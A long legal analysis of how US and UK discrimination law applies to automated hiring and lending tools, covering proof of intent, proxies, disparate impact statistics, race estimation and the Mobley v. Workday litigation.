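Intent in discrimination law does not require hostility. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a city department's pension plan. Men and women of the same age, salary and service received the same monthly pension. The department made women contribute 14.84% more than men because women live longer on average, so the average woman's pension cost more. Nobody disputed that the department's life tables were accurate.

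The department still lost. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Title VII protects individuals, and many women die before the average man. Such a woman took home less pay throughout her career because of her sex and received no extra benefit in retirement to make up for it. The department argued that it had charged for longevity, not sex, but it had used only sex to predict longevity. Stevens also found that a real difference in cost is no defence to discrimination under Title VII. The Court refused to order refunds because a conscientious pension administrator could have thought the plan lawful, but that good faith did not excuse the violation.

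Under *Manhart*, accuracy is no defence when a protected trait is one of a model's inputs. An employer that used sex to predict how long recruits would stay could not defend the model by showing that its predictions were right. Buying the model from someone else would probably not protect the employer either. In *Arizona v. Norris* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held a state liable for offering its employees a retirement plan that paid women smaller monthly pensions than men for equal contributions, even though private insurers had set the rates.

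When a rule does not mention the trait, the claimant needs other proof of purpose. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil-service exam above every non-veteran, and over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, a non-veteran, earned the second-highest score on a 1971 exam for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners. The preference put her sixth, behind five male veterans, and a veteran with a lower score got the job.

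Feeney argued that legislators must have intended a result that was so certain. Justice Potter Stewart accepted that they had foreseen it, but held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than foresight. The legislature must have "selected or reaffirmed" the rule at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its harm to women. The preference apparently began as a way to help older Civil War veterans, and it also disadvantaged many men who had never served. In a footnote, Stewart added that an inevitable effect can support a strong inference that the decision-maker wanted it. Here, the preference's history and legitimate goal outweighed that inference.

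*Feeney* interpreted the Constitution, but courts often borrow its definition of intent for claims under statutes. The Los Angeles pension plan in *Manhart* sorted people by sex, so the department's innocent reason made no difference. Feeney had to prove that Massachusetts's reason was not innocent, because the state sorted people by military service. Much of the disagreement about software concerns models that have no field for sex or race but behave as if they did.

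### But-for cause and motivating factors

The claimant also has to connect the trait to the decision. A trait is a *but-for cause* if changing the person's trait would have changed the decision. The Supreme Court stressed in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that it need not be the only cause. Age claims require but-for cause, under *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), and so do claims under section 1981.

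Title VII claims have been easier to prove since 1991. Under section 703(m), a claimant can establish a violation by showing that race, color, religion, sex or national origin was a *motivating factor*, even if other factors also motivated the employer. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the claimant can get a declaration, some kinds of court order and legal fees, but not damages, back pay or a job.

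Suppose a screening model takes six points off every Black applicant's score, and the employer rejects everyone below 65. One Black applicant scores 62. Without the deduction she would have scored 68 and passed, so race is a but-for cause of her rejection. Another scores 50 and would have failed even without the deduction, with 56. Because race is not a but-for cause of his rejection, he has no claim under section 1981, but he may be able to establish a violation under Title VII and recover his legal fees. He would first have to persuade a court that a deduction in a formula can be a "motivating" factor.

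### Inferring intent from one decision

An express rule, like the one in *Manhart*, makes proof easy, because the claimant can simply point to it. Most employers leave no such rule, so the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) set out a way to prove intent indirectly. Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, had joined a "stall-in" meant to block traffic to and from the company's plant at rush hour. When he later applied for a job there, the company turned him down. The Court divided the proof into three steps:

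1. The claimant makes a prima facie case by showing that he belongs to a racial minority, applied for a job he was qualified for, and was rejected, and that the employer went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason.
3. The claimant shows that the reason is a *pretext*, a cover for discrimination.

Green had completed the first step and the company the second. For the third, the Court said that evidence that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious would be especially relevant. Statistics on the company's treatment of minority workers might help too, but the Court warned in a footnote that they might not settle why the company had rejected a particular person.

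A qualified applicant rejected by résumé-screening software can usually establish a prima facie case of discrimination. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection, and it will point to the low score. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court required the employer's explanation to be clear and reasonably specific, so the applicant can argue that a score doesn't meet this standard unless the employer says what it measures.

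The third step is harder when software makes the decision. A manager who overlooks a gap in a white applicant's work history, but not in a Black applicant's, has treated similar people differently. A model with fixed weights and no information about race gives identical files the same score, so comparing applicants won't reveal different treatment, even if the designer chose the weights to exclude Black people. The claimant needs evidence of how the designer chose the weights.

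### Evidence about how a rule came to be

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp* (1977) lists the kinds of evidence that can reveal a purpose behind a neutral decision. A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for low-cost housing. Minorities made up 18% of the area's population but 40% of the income groups eligible to live there. The Court held that a racial purpose need not be the main one, but found too little evidence that it had played any part. The same kinds of evidence can be looked for in a firm's records of its software:

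| Evidence | The rezoning refusal | A dispute over software |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Arguably fell more heavily on minorities | Selection rates by group |
| History | The village had zoned the area for single-family homes since 1959 | Past discrimination by the firm, or earlier complaints about the tool |
| Sequence of events | Nothing suspicious; a sudden change of zoning on news of the plan would have been | A new feature or cut-off soon after more applicants arrive from one group |
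| Unusual procedure | The village never asked its planner's opinion, but nobody proved that it normally would have | A launch without the firm's normal checks |
| Unusual criteria | The village had applied its zoning policy fairly consistently | A choice of the less accurate of two models, with the larger disparity |
| Statements | The minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning | Emails, design documents and written instructions to a language model |

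Software teams often keep earlier versions of a model and notes on why they changed it, so a claimant who gets access to these records may find more evidence than a claimant in a zoning dispute would. But a government defendant can still defeat the constitutional claim entirely by proving that it would have made the same decision without the racial purpose. Under Title VII, a claimant could still recover legal fees even if the defendant proved this.

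### When statistics prove intent

Statistics can sometimes provide most of the evidence of disparate treatment. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government accused a trucking company of keeping Black and Hispanic workers out of its long-distance driving jobs. In 1971, eight of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black and five were Hispanic, and the company had hired all eight Black drivers after the litigation began. The government also presented more than 40 specific instances of discrimination. The Supreme Court agreed that discrimination was the company's regular practice.

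Later that year, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the Court said that a gross disparity alone could be enough to make a prima facie case. The suburban St. Louis district had hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 were Black. Whether that number was suspiciously low depended on the Black share of the pool of available teachers. If *n* is the number of hires and *p* is that share, race-blind hiring would produce about *np* Black teachers. The standard deviation, a measure of how far chance usually moves the result, is √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

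| Pool | Black share | Expected Black hires | Standard deviation | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and suburbs | 15.4% | 62 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Suburbs only | 5.7% | 23 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

The Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as hard to attribute to chance. The district's gap suggested discrimination when measured against the larger pool, but could have been due to chance when measured against the smaller one. The city had a policy of employing equal numbers of Black and white teachers, which may have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide which pool was the right comparison.

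Statistics did not prove intent in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. He relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases in the state. After the researchers accounted for 39 non-racial factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for defendants charged with killing white people as for those charged with killing Black people. The Court assumed the study was sound but ruled against him, five to four. It reasoned that each sentence came from a different jury weighing many facts about one defendant, so a statewide pattern could not establish what McCleskey's jurors had intended. The majority distinguished employment cases, which involve fewer decision-makers and fewer variables.

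A résumé screener avoids the problem of many juries because a single process produces all the scores. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that models provide unusually clear statistical evidence, since they apply the same criteria to every file and an investigator can rerun them with altered inputs. But their essay is about disparate impact, and the advantage is smaller when a plaintiff must prove intent. In *Teamsters*, the company had no convincing innocent explanation for the near absence of Black drivers, whereas a developer can usually say that the chosen features predicted the outcome. Statistics can show that the model caused the disparity without showing why anyone adopted it.

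### A protected trait coded into the rule

*EEOC v. iTutorGroup* is the clearest software case. EEOC (2022) sued three related companies that hired tutors in the United States to teach online, alleging that they had programmed their recruitment software to reject older applicants. According to the EEOC (2023), the cut-offs were 55 for women and 60 for men, and the software rejected more than 200 qualified people. HR Dive reports that one of them gave her real date of birth and was immediately rejected. She applied again about a day later with the same information but a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

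The companies denied the allegations but paid $365,000 to settle, less than $1,825 for each rejected applicant. They had already stopped hiring in the United States. If they resume, the settlement requires them to notify and interview the people they allegedly turned away, and bars them from asking applicants for birth dates.

No court ruled on the case, but intent would have been easy to show if the allegations were true. Somebody chose the ages and wrote them into the software, and the companies used it to decide whom to hire, so the intent would be the companies' own. Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement* quotes the agency's chair at the time, Charlotte Burrows: "Even when technology automates the discrimination, the employer is still responsible". If older tutors did worse on average, the companies might have offered that as a defense, but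 it would be a weak one after *Manhart*. Using different ages for men and women was also a distinction by sex.

More than one party can have the necessary intent. In 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, for disparate treatment under the Fair Housing Act. Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination* explains that Meta had classified users by race, sex and other protected traits and let advertisers aim housing advertisements at those groups. Meta created the categories, and an advertiser who chose to exclude Black users would also have made a discriminatory choice. Meta settled and paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Act allowed, according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025).

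### A proxy chosen on purpose

An employer cannot avoid liability by using a stand-in for a protected trait. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court distinguished a stand-in from a factor that only correlates with the trait. The company had fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he would have earned a pension, which depended on ten years' service. The Court held that firing someone over years of service is not in itself age discrimination, although older workers tend to have served longer. It would be different if an employer singled out people close to earning a pension because it assumed they were old.

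Under *Feeney*, the lender that scores borrowers by district discriminated intentionally only if racial make-up was part of its reason for picking the district. The code, the scores and the rejected applicants would be the same whatever the reason. Chien and colleagues note that algorithmic fairness researchers often equate disparate treatment with the use of a protected variable. Someone who checked only the model's inputs would therefore clear the lender even if it had picked the district for its racial make-up.

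Sometimes a feature's label shows why someone chose it. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2016 report that Facebook sorted users by "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers exclude some of these groups. Katyal considers the term a euphemism for race. Facebook first defended the categories as a way to show people relevant advertisements, then removed them for housing, credit and employment about three months later. More often, a claimant will need emails or the timing of a change to show why someone chose a feature.

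The relevant intent is that of whoever chose the proxy. If a vendor chose it secretly, an employer that bought the model in good faith may have had no discriminatory purpose. *Norris* helps the claimant less here, because the insurers' tables in that case openly distinguished between men and women, and the state could see what it was offering its employees.

### A model trained on biased decisions

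A model can also learn to discriminate from records of past choices. Amazon trained a résumé screener on ten years of applications and abandoned it in 2017. According to Brookings, the system had learned the company's preference for men and marked down résumés that mentioned women's sports teams or women's colleges. Although Amazon had not expected this, Brookings regards it as disparate treatment because the system looked for signs that an applicant was a woman and penalised her for them.

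*Feeney* gives that view some support. The Court declined to treat the veterans' preference as a rule about sex partly because it disadvantaged so many men. Hardly any men attend women's colleges, so a penalty for attending one is difficult to explain as anything but a penalty for being a woman. The same reasoning would not cover a model that had learned to favour a hobby slightly more common among men.

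It is harder to identify a person who intended the discrimination. The managers who preferred men may have discriminated, but against earlier applicants. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer is liable when a biased supervisor deliberately causes a dismissal that someone else formally orders. That supervisor has a particular employee in mind, whereas a manager who unfairly rated women in 2015 was not thinking of a woman the software would reject years later.

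The claimant has a better chance of proving intent by focusing on the developers. If they knew that the old decisions were discriminatory and used them because they wanted the same results, they had a discriminatory purpose. If they only failed to check, they were careless but did not intend to discriminate. The claimant could instead argue, as Brookings does, that the company used a rule based on sex, whether or not it knew it was doing so.

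### Keeping a model after learning of its disparity

Suppose an employer's audit finds that its screener passes 30% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants, and the employer keeps using it. Brookings suggests that a court may be able to infer that the employer intends the result. *Feeney* makes this possible because a decision-maker can form a discriminatory purpose when reaffirming a rule, as well as when adopting it. But *Feeney* also makes the claim difficult, because the Court upheld Massachusetts's veterans' preference even though legislators had known for decades whom it helped and had extended it to new veterans.

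A plaintiff therefore needs evidence beyond the employer's knowledge of the disparity. An employer that keeps the screener because it predicts performance better than any other has probably acted in spite of the disparity. If its engineers offered an equally accurate model with half the gap at no extra cost, and managers refused it without giving a reason, the inference of a discriminatory purpose is much stronger. The intent that matters is that of the managers who saw the audit and made the choice. A vendor may have seen similar results from many customers, but in 2024 the court in *Mobley v. Workday* dismissed the intentional discrimination claim while letting disparate impact claims continue.

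An employer could also have an innocent reason to keep the model unchanged, since *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) allows workers to sue over some changes made to help another racial group. A rule that treated knowledge as intent would give employers a reason not to test, because an employer that never measures its selection rates cannot have kept the model on account of them.

### A language model that reacts to a name

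An employer might ask a language model to rate each résumé out of ten without mentioning race. If the model rates the same résumé lower when the name is Jamal than when it is Greg, race appears to have affected the rating even though nobody asked the model to consider it.

Researchers have found that language models can respond differently to people based on race or sex. Kim and Eisler cite a 2025 study by Jiafu An and colleagues, who had several language models score about 361,000 résumés. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but gave Black men lower ones. Brookings describes an experiment in which models advised offering more for a used bicycle or car when the seller's name sounded white. In another, GPT-4 was less likely to recommend advanced scans for Black patients than for white patients with the same symptoms. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested,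 so these experiments cannot show how a particular employer's current system behaves.

Some scholars conclude that intent is the wrong test for AI systems. Yavar Bathaee argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that legal tests of intent fail when nobody can explain how a system reached its decision. Banks and colleagues call the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" for AI. They also doubt that courts would treat a model as classifying people by race just because it has recreated race from other information. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), the Supreme Court accepted a prosecutor's reason for removing jurors as race neutral, even though it might exclude a disproportionate number of Latinos.

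Software's opacity alone is a weak reason to give up on proving intent. Kim and Eisler call human cognition "the original black box", and courts have always had to infer a manager's reasons from what the manager did. A language model is easier to investigate in one respect, because an attribute-swap test can change the name and keep everything else the same. The stronger reason is that even when such a test shows what caused the rating, there may be no person who intended it.

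A second position is that relying on the trait is enough to prove disparate treatment. In *Manhart*, Stevens asked whether the department would have treated a person differently "but for that person's sex", and the Court used a similar comparison in *Bostock*. If changing a name to one that suggests another race changes the rating, the applicant can argue that she lost the job because of race. Section 703(a)(1) uses the words "because of" and does not mention motive. But the Los Angeles department in *Manhart* had deliberately written sex into its plan, and in *Teamsters* the Court described proof of a discriminatory motive as critical, though a court can sometimes infer it from a difference in treatment. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a difference in treatment that nobody chose is enough.

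Other writers look for intent in the choices people made about the system. In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), Aziz Huq discusses how a designer's bias can enter through the choice of training data and features, though he finds existing constitutional doctrine a poor fit for algorithms. For a résumé screener, the relevant choices include whether to give the model applicants' names, what instructions to give it, and what to do with test results. This approach fits current law best, but it does not cover an employer that never suspected a problem.

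An employer that keeps using software after learning that names affect its results is in a worse position than one that learns only of unequal selection rates. Unequal rates can come from a rule that treats every applicant alike, as in *Feeney*. If swapping only the name changes the result, that suggests the system treats otherwise identical people differently by race. Once managers know this, their decision to keep using it looks much more like the pension plan in *Manhart*, where an innocent reason was no defence. The intent would be the employer's, and also the vendor's if the vendor knew and was itself covered by the statute.

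### Direct discrimination in the United Kingdom

Motive matters less in British law. Under section 13 of the Equality Act 2010, *direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The main authority on motive is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James and his wife were both 61, but he had to pay 75p and she got in free. The council wanted to help people with less money, but the House of Lords held, three to two, that it had discriminated directly, because James would not have had to pay if he had been a woman. Except in age cases, a defendant generally cannot justify direct discrimination by showing a good reason for it.

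Lawyers have mostly treated biased algorithms as indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. But *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, argues that some kinds of bias in widely used systems can amount to direct discrimination, which the deployer would have no chance to justify. A screener that penalised women's colleges would be a strong candidate for direct discrimination, and nobody would need to show that the company wanted to exclude women.

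Software was reproducing biased human decisions as early as the 1980s, when St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program written to match its staff's earlier selections. The program gave lower marks to women and to people with names that looked non-European. In 1988, the Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated.

The Equality Act also helps a claimant who cannot inspect the software. If the facts would allow a court to find discrimination without another explanation, section 136 requires the defendant to prove that it did not discriminate. An applicant whose rating rose when she changed only her name would have a good case for invoking that rule, and an employer that could not explain its own system would struggle to meet that burden. British law still distinguishes between using a protected trait and using something loosely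 correlated with it. The lender that scores people by district would normally face a claim of indirect discrimination, and could defend the model by justifying its effects.

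## How to show that an automated decision has a disparate impact

Under section 703(k) of Title VII, a claimant must make out a prima facie case of disparate impact before the employer has to prove business necessity. To do this, she must name the practice, choose the people to compare, measure the gap between them, and show that the practice caused it.

A hypothetical employer receives applications from 1,000 white people and 400 Black people. Its screening software first rejects anyone without three years of continuous employment, which leaves 600 white and 168 Black applicants. It then scores the rest and selects half of each group, 300 white and 84 Black applicants.

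### Naming the practice

A rejected applicant could challenge the whole screener or only the three-year rule. To choose well, she needs the selection rates and impact ratios for each stage. The *selection rate* is the share of a group that gets through, and the *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

| Stage | White applicants | Black applicants | Impact ratio |
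|---|---|---|---|
| Three years' continuous employment | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 168 of 400 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Score, among those left | 300 of 600 (50%) | 84 of 168 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Both stages | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 0.70 |

The whole gap comes from the first stage, so she should identify the three-year rule as the practice she is challenging. If the employer kept no separate records for each stage, the 1991 amendment may allow her to challenge the whole process as one practice.

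Claimants have had much more trouble when many people made the decisions using their own judgment. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), a few women sued on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former female employees. Women held about 70% of the hourly jobs in Wal-Mart's stores and 33% of the management jobs. The company let local managers decide pay and promotion largely as they saw fit, and the women argued that this discretion had favoured men across the country.

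To sue as a class in Wal-Mart v. Dukes, the female employees needed a question whose answer would help resolve every member's claim at once. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that they had none. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that thousands of managers had made millions of decisions for different reasons, so an answer about one store would reveal little about another. He considered leaving managers free to decide the opposite of a uniform practice. The women's statistics compared regions, and a few stores could have produced a regional gap.

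*Dukes* was a ruling about class actions, and it did not overturn *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), in which the Court accepted that a policy of leaving decisions to supervisors can have a disparate impact. But a woman suing alone over one store seldom has enough data to prove a disparate impact.

Scalia contrasted Wal-Mart's managers with a company that gives every applicant the same biased test. Everyone who took such a test could plainly sue together. A résumé screener that applies one formula to every file looks much more like the test. It looks less like the test if each recruiter sets a different cut-off or writes separate instructions to a language model, because the claimant then has to find something all those versions have in common.

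### Choosing the comparison pool

For screening software, the natural comparison pool is everyone it assessed, though either side may argue for a different one. Suppose the employer argues that only qualified applicants count, as *Wards Cove* suggests, and defines them as people with three years of continuous employment. The software selected exactly half of each group among those people, so the disparity disappears. A court should reject that pool because using it assumes that the challenged rule is a proper qualification, which the employer has not yet proved. But applicants who lack an undisputed qualification, such as a nursing licence for a nursing job, do not belong in the comparison.

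Applicants may also be the wrong pool to study if a rule has discouraged others from applying. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Together, these limits excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. The state objected that the claimant had not studied its actual applicants, but the Supreme Court accepted the national figures, partly because people who know they will fail a published requirement may never apply.

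That reasoning would help someone challenging the three-year rule if the employer had advertised it. It helps less against a model with secret criteria, because criteria can't discourage people who don't know about them. In that case, the claimant usually needs the employer's own figures.

### Measuring the gap

The EEOC's four-fifths rule is the simplest measure. The screener's impact ratio is 0.70, below the 0.8 threshold, so under the rule, the gap is a sign of disparate impact. Chien and colleagues object that machine-learning researchers often treat this rule of thumb as if it were the law.

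A ratio does not take account of how many people applied. A *significance test* does, by estimating how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. For two selection rates the usual formula is:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for everyone. The screener selected 384 of 1,400 people, so *p* is 0.274. The bottom of the fraction is √(0.274 × 0.726 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)), or about 0.0264. The gap of 0.09 divided by 0.0264 gives a *z* of about 3.4. If both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap this large in either direction would occur less than once in a thousand times. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant when *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty. That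 threshold is close to the lower end of the "two or three standard deviations" in *Hazelwood*.

For this employer the two measures agree. They can also point in opposite directions:

| Employer | White selected | Black selected | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 0.70 | 3.4 |
| Small firm | 15 of 50 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0.67 | 0.85 |
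| Very large firm | 15,000 of 50,000 (30%) | 5,700 of 20,000 (28.5%) | 0.95 | 3.9 |

The small firm fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but selecting two more Black applicants would have made its rates equal. Its figures are weak evidence of a disparity, and also weak evidence of fairness, because a sample this small would often miss a real disparity. The very large firm passes the rule comfortably, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap like the one it has, and it would have had to select another 300 Black applicants to make its rates equal.

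Section 703(k) sets no numerical threshold for disparate impact. Under the EEOC's guidelines, a large gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, and a small gap may count if it is statistically and practically significant. Courts have not settled how much practical significance matters. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 1.3% of Black police officers and 0.3% of white officers failed a hair drug test. The Black officers' pass rate was 99% of the white officers' rate, but their failure rate was more than four times as high. A federal appeals court held that the officers could make their prima facie case with a statistically significant gap, without also showing that the gap was large in practice.

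The disagreement over whether statistical significance is enough to show disparate impact matters more when software makes the decisions. With millions of applications, even a tiny difference in selection rates will be statistically significant, so a test based only on the *z*-score would flag almost every widely used screener. A claimant against a large company is better off also reporting the size of the gap and the number of people affected.

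The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent. If one person sends the same résumé to a hundred jobs and is rejected each time, those rejections are not independent. An analyst who counts applications instead of people has to correct for this, or *z* will be too high.

### Showing that the practice caused it

In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court called for "robust causality", so that defendants do not answer for disparities they did not create. A real gap in the totals can have an innocent source. Suppose a company uses a screener for two kinds of job:

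| Job | White selected | Black selected |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| Customer support | 320 of 800 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Total | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 70 of 400 (17.5%) |

The overall impact ratio is 0.51, but the screener selected the two groups at the same rate for each job. A larger share of the Black applicants applied for the job that was harder to get. The claimant's expert should therefore compare applicants within each job and then combine the results.

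The most direct evidence that part of a program caused a disparity comes from running the program again without that part. In the first example, an expert could switch off the three-year rule and run the scoring stage on all 1,400 applicants. If the selection rates come out equal, the rule caused the gap. If the scoring stage also gives lower scores for breaks in employment, much of the gap will remain, and the claimant will have to challenge both the rule and the scoring.

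The plaintiff also has to show that the software's output affected who was hired. This is easy if the software rejects applicants by itself. If it only shows recruiters a score, she needs evidence that they follow it, because a low score that no recruiter looked at cannot have kept anyone from getting a job.

### When a fair total hides an unfair stage

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer cannot defend a test that has a disparate impact by showing that the final results were fair. Four Black employees of a state welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for nearly two years, but failed a written test they had to pass to keep the job. About 80% of white candidates passed, compared with 54% of Black candidates, an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted a higher share of the Black candidates (11 of 48, or 23%) than of the white candidates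 (35 of 259, or 13.5%).

Justice William Brennan, writing for a majority of five, held that this "bottom line" did not defeat the claim, because Section 703(a)(2) protects individuals from practices that deprive them of opportunities. The four employees had lost their chance at promotion at the test stage, and the state's later promotion of other Black people did not change that. Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that disparate impact is a theory about groups, so it makes little sense to find one where the group as a whole did better. He feared that employers would give up tests or adopt quotas.

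*Teal* is important for hiring software, which often works in stages. Even if the employer in the first example equalised its final selections, the 232 Black applicants rejected under the three-year rule could still sue. The decision applies most clearly to a stage that rejects people outright. It is harder to apply to one feature among hundreds in a single score, because a low value on that feature may not exclude anyone.

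### Are algorithms easier to challenge than people?

Kim and Eisler argue that disparate impact law can handle algorithms well, although most legal scholars have expected it to struggle with them. They call an algorithm *consistent* because it treats every file alike, *replicable* because an expert can rerun it, and *flat* because it is a single process, without the mixture of mood, habit, workplace culture and bias behind a human decision.

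Each property helps with a step of the prima facie case. Consistency makes the statistics less noisy, replicability helps prove causation, and flatness gives the claimant the single practice that was missing in *Dukes*. Kim and Eisler also think the "black box" objection is irrelevant at this stage, because the claimant can show how a practice affects different groups without knowing how it works inside, and that effect is what the claimant has to show. They accept that a language model may rate the same résumé differently on two occasions, but say its pattern across many résumés is stable enough to test.

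The argument is persuasive for one fixed model that decides alone. It is weaker for the systems many employers use, in which several tools feed into one another, customers choose the settings and recruiters make the final decision. Vendors also update their models, so the version that rejected someone in 2023 may no longer exist. And a test on a sample of résumés shows a disparity in that sample, while a court will want to know whether there was one among the people who actually applied.

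A bigger problem for the view that the law suits algorithms well, as Kim and Eisler concede, is that very few cases have succeeded. They blame a lack of information. Rejected applicants seldom have the selection rates, and even those who know that software assessed them may not know which program in a chain rejected them.

Three proposed remedies are to let testers send in fictitious applications and sue over the results, to make companies report outcomes by group, and to give regulators a right to those totals without access to source code. The reporting requirement is modeled on the annual workforce report that the EEOC now proposes to end.

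### When nobody has recorded race

Even if a claimant obtains records of the decisions, they may not include race. Employers often invite applicants to state their race, but many applicants leave the question blank, and landlords seldom ask. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to collect this information, but Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about race for other kinds of credit.

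The usual solution is to estimate race from surname and address. The best-known method, *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, combines census figures on both. Suppose 20% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 80% are white, and Black Americans are nine times as likely as white Americans to live in her neighbourhood. Her surname gives odds of 20 to 80 that she is Black. Multiplying by nine for the neighbourhood makes the odds 180 to 80, a probability of about 69%. The CFPB and the Justice Department used such estimates in a 2013 case against the lender Ally over mark-ups on car loans, and Ally settled for $98 million.

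The analyst then has to use the probabilities to assign applicants to groups, and errors in these assignments can change the result. Suppose that in the first example the method labels 40% of the Black applicants as white and 16% of the white applicants as Black, and that these errors are unrelated to who was selected. There would still appear to be 400 Black applicants, but 160 of them would be white. The apparent selection rates would be 24.6% for Black applicants and 28.6% for white applicants. The impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.86 and *z* would fall from 3.4 to 1.5, so neither test would detect the disparity that both detected with the correct labels.

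Errors in guessing race can also exaggerate a gap. The method is most likely to identify Black people correctly if they live in segregated neighbourhoods. The hypothetical lender that scored borrowers by district approved everyone in the north and no one in the south, so it approved 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. An analyst who guessed race from the district alone would label everyone in the north white and everyone in the south Black, and would report approval rates of 100% for white applicants and zero for Black applicants.

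An analyst can reduce the problem by using each person's probability of belonging to a group as a weight instead of assigning each person to one group, though this does not remove the second kind of error. It is better to ask a sample of applicants for their race and check the estimates against their answers. Age is easier to estimate because most résumés give a graduation year. No comparable method exists for disability, because names and addresses contain almost no information about it.

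### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case about hiring software has raised nearly all of these difficulties. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and long experience in finance and IT support. From 2017 on, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to run their application sites and help screen candidates. Every company rejected him. One of the jobs closely matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. Another time, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

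Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it lacked detail, but let him file another (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). She ruled on the second complaint that July (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they make a plausible claim.

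| Theory | Ruling in July 2024 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday is its customers' agent | Allowed | They had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants |
| Workday is an employment agency | Dismissed | Mobley found the jobs himself; an agency finds candidates for employers |
| Workday is an indirect employer | Not decided | The agency theory was enough |
| Disparate impact by race, age and disability | Allowed | He had plausibly alleged a practice, a disparity and a cause |
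| Intentional discrimination by race and age | Dismissed | He alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended the result |
| Aiding discrimination, under California law | Dismissed, with leave to amend | He named no employer that had discriminated, and no facts showing that Workday knew of it |

The ruling on agency matters most to vendors. Title VII, the age statute and the ADA all define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Workday argued that this makes employers liable for their agents but doesn't make the agents themselves liable. Lin asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor secretly builds a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, and that the employers using it don't know this. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know what the tool did to be liable for intentional discrimination, so under Workday's reading nobody would be liable.

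Under Lin's reasoning, the maker of a spreadsheet program is not an employer's agent even if the employer uses the program to sort workers by date of birth and drop everyone over 40. The program takes no part in deciding whom to hire, whereas Workday's tools allegedly recommended some people and rejected others.

The evidence of disparity was weak by the standards of the four steps. Mobley had no selection rates for any group and could point only to his own rejections. Lin compared him to a hundred qualified applicants who had all been rejected by one employer. But Mobley's applications came from one person with one work history, and in a crowded market a run of rejections is not necessarily strong evidence of disparity. If each application had a 2% chance of success, whatever his race, a hundred rejections in a row would happen about 13% of the time. Lin also relied on Mobley's allegations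 about biased training data and on the rejections that arrived in the middle of the night. Together these were enough for the case to proceed, though they would not be enough to win it.

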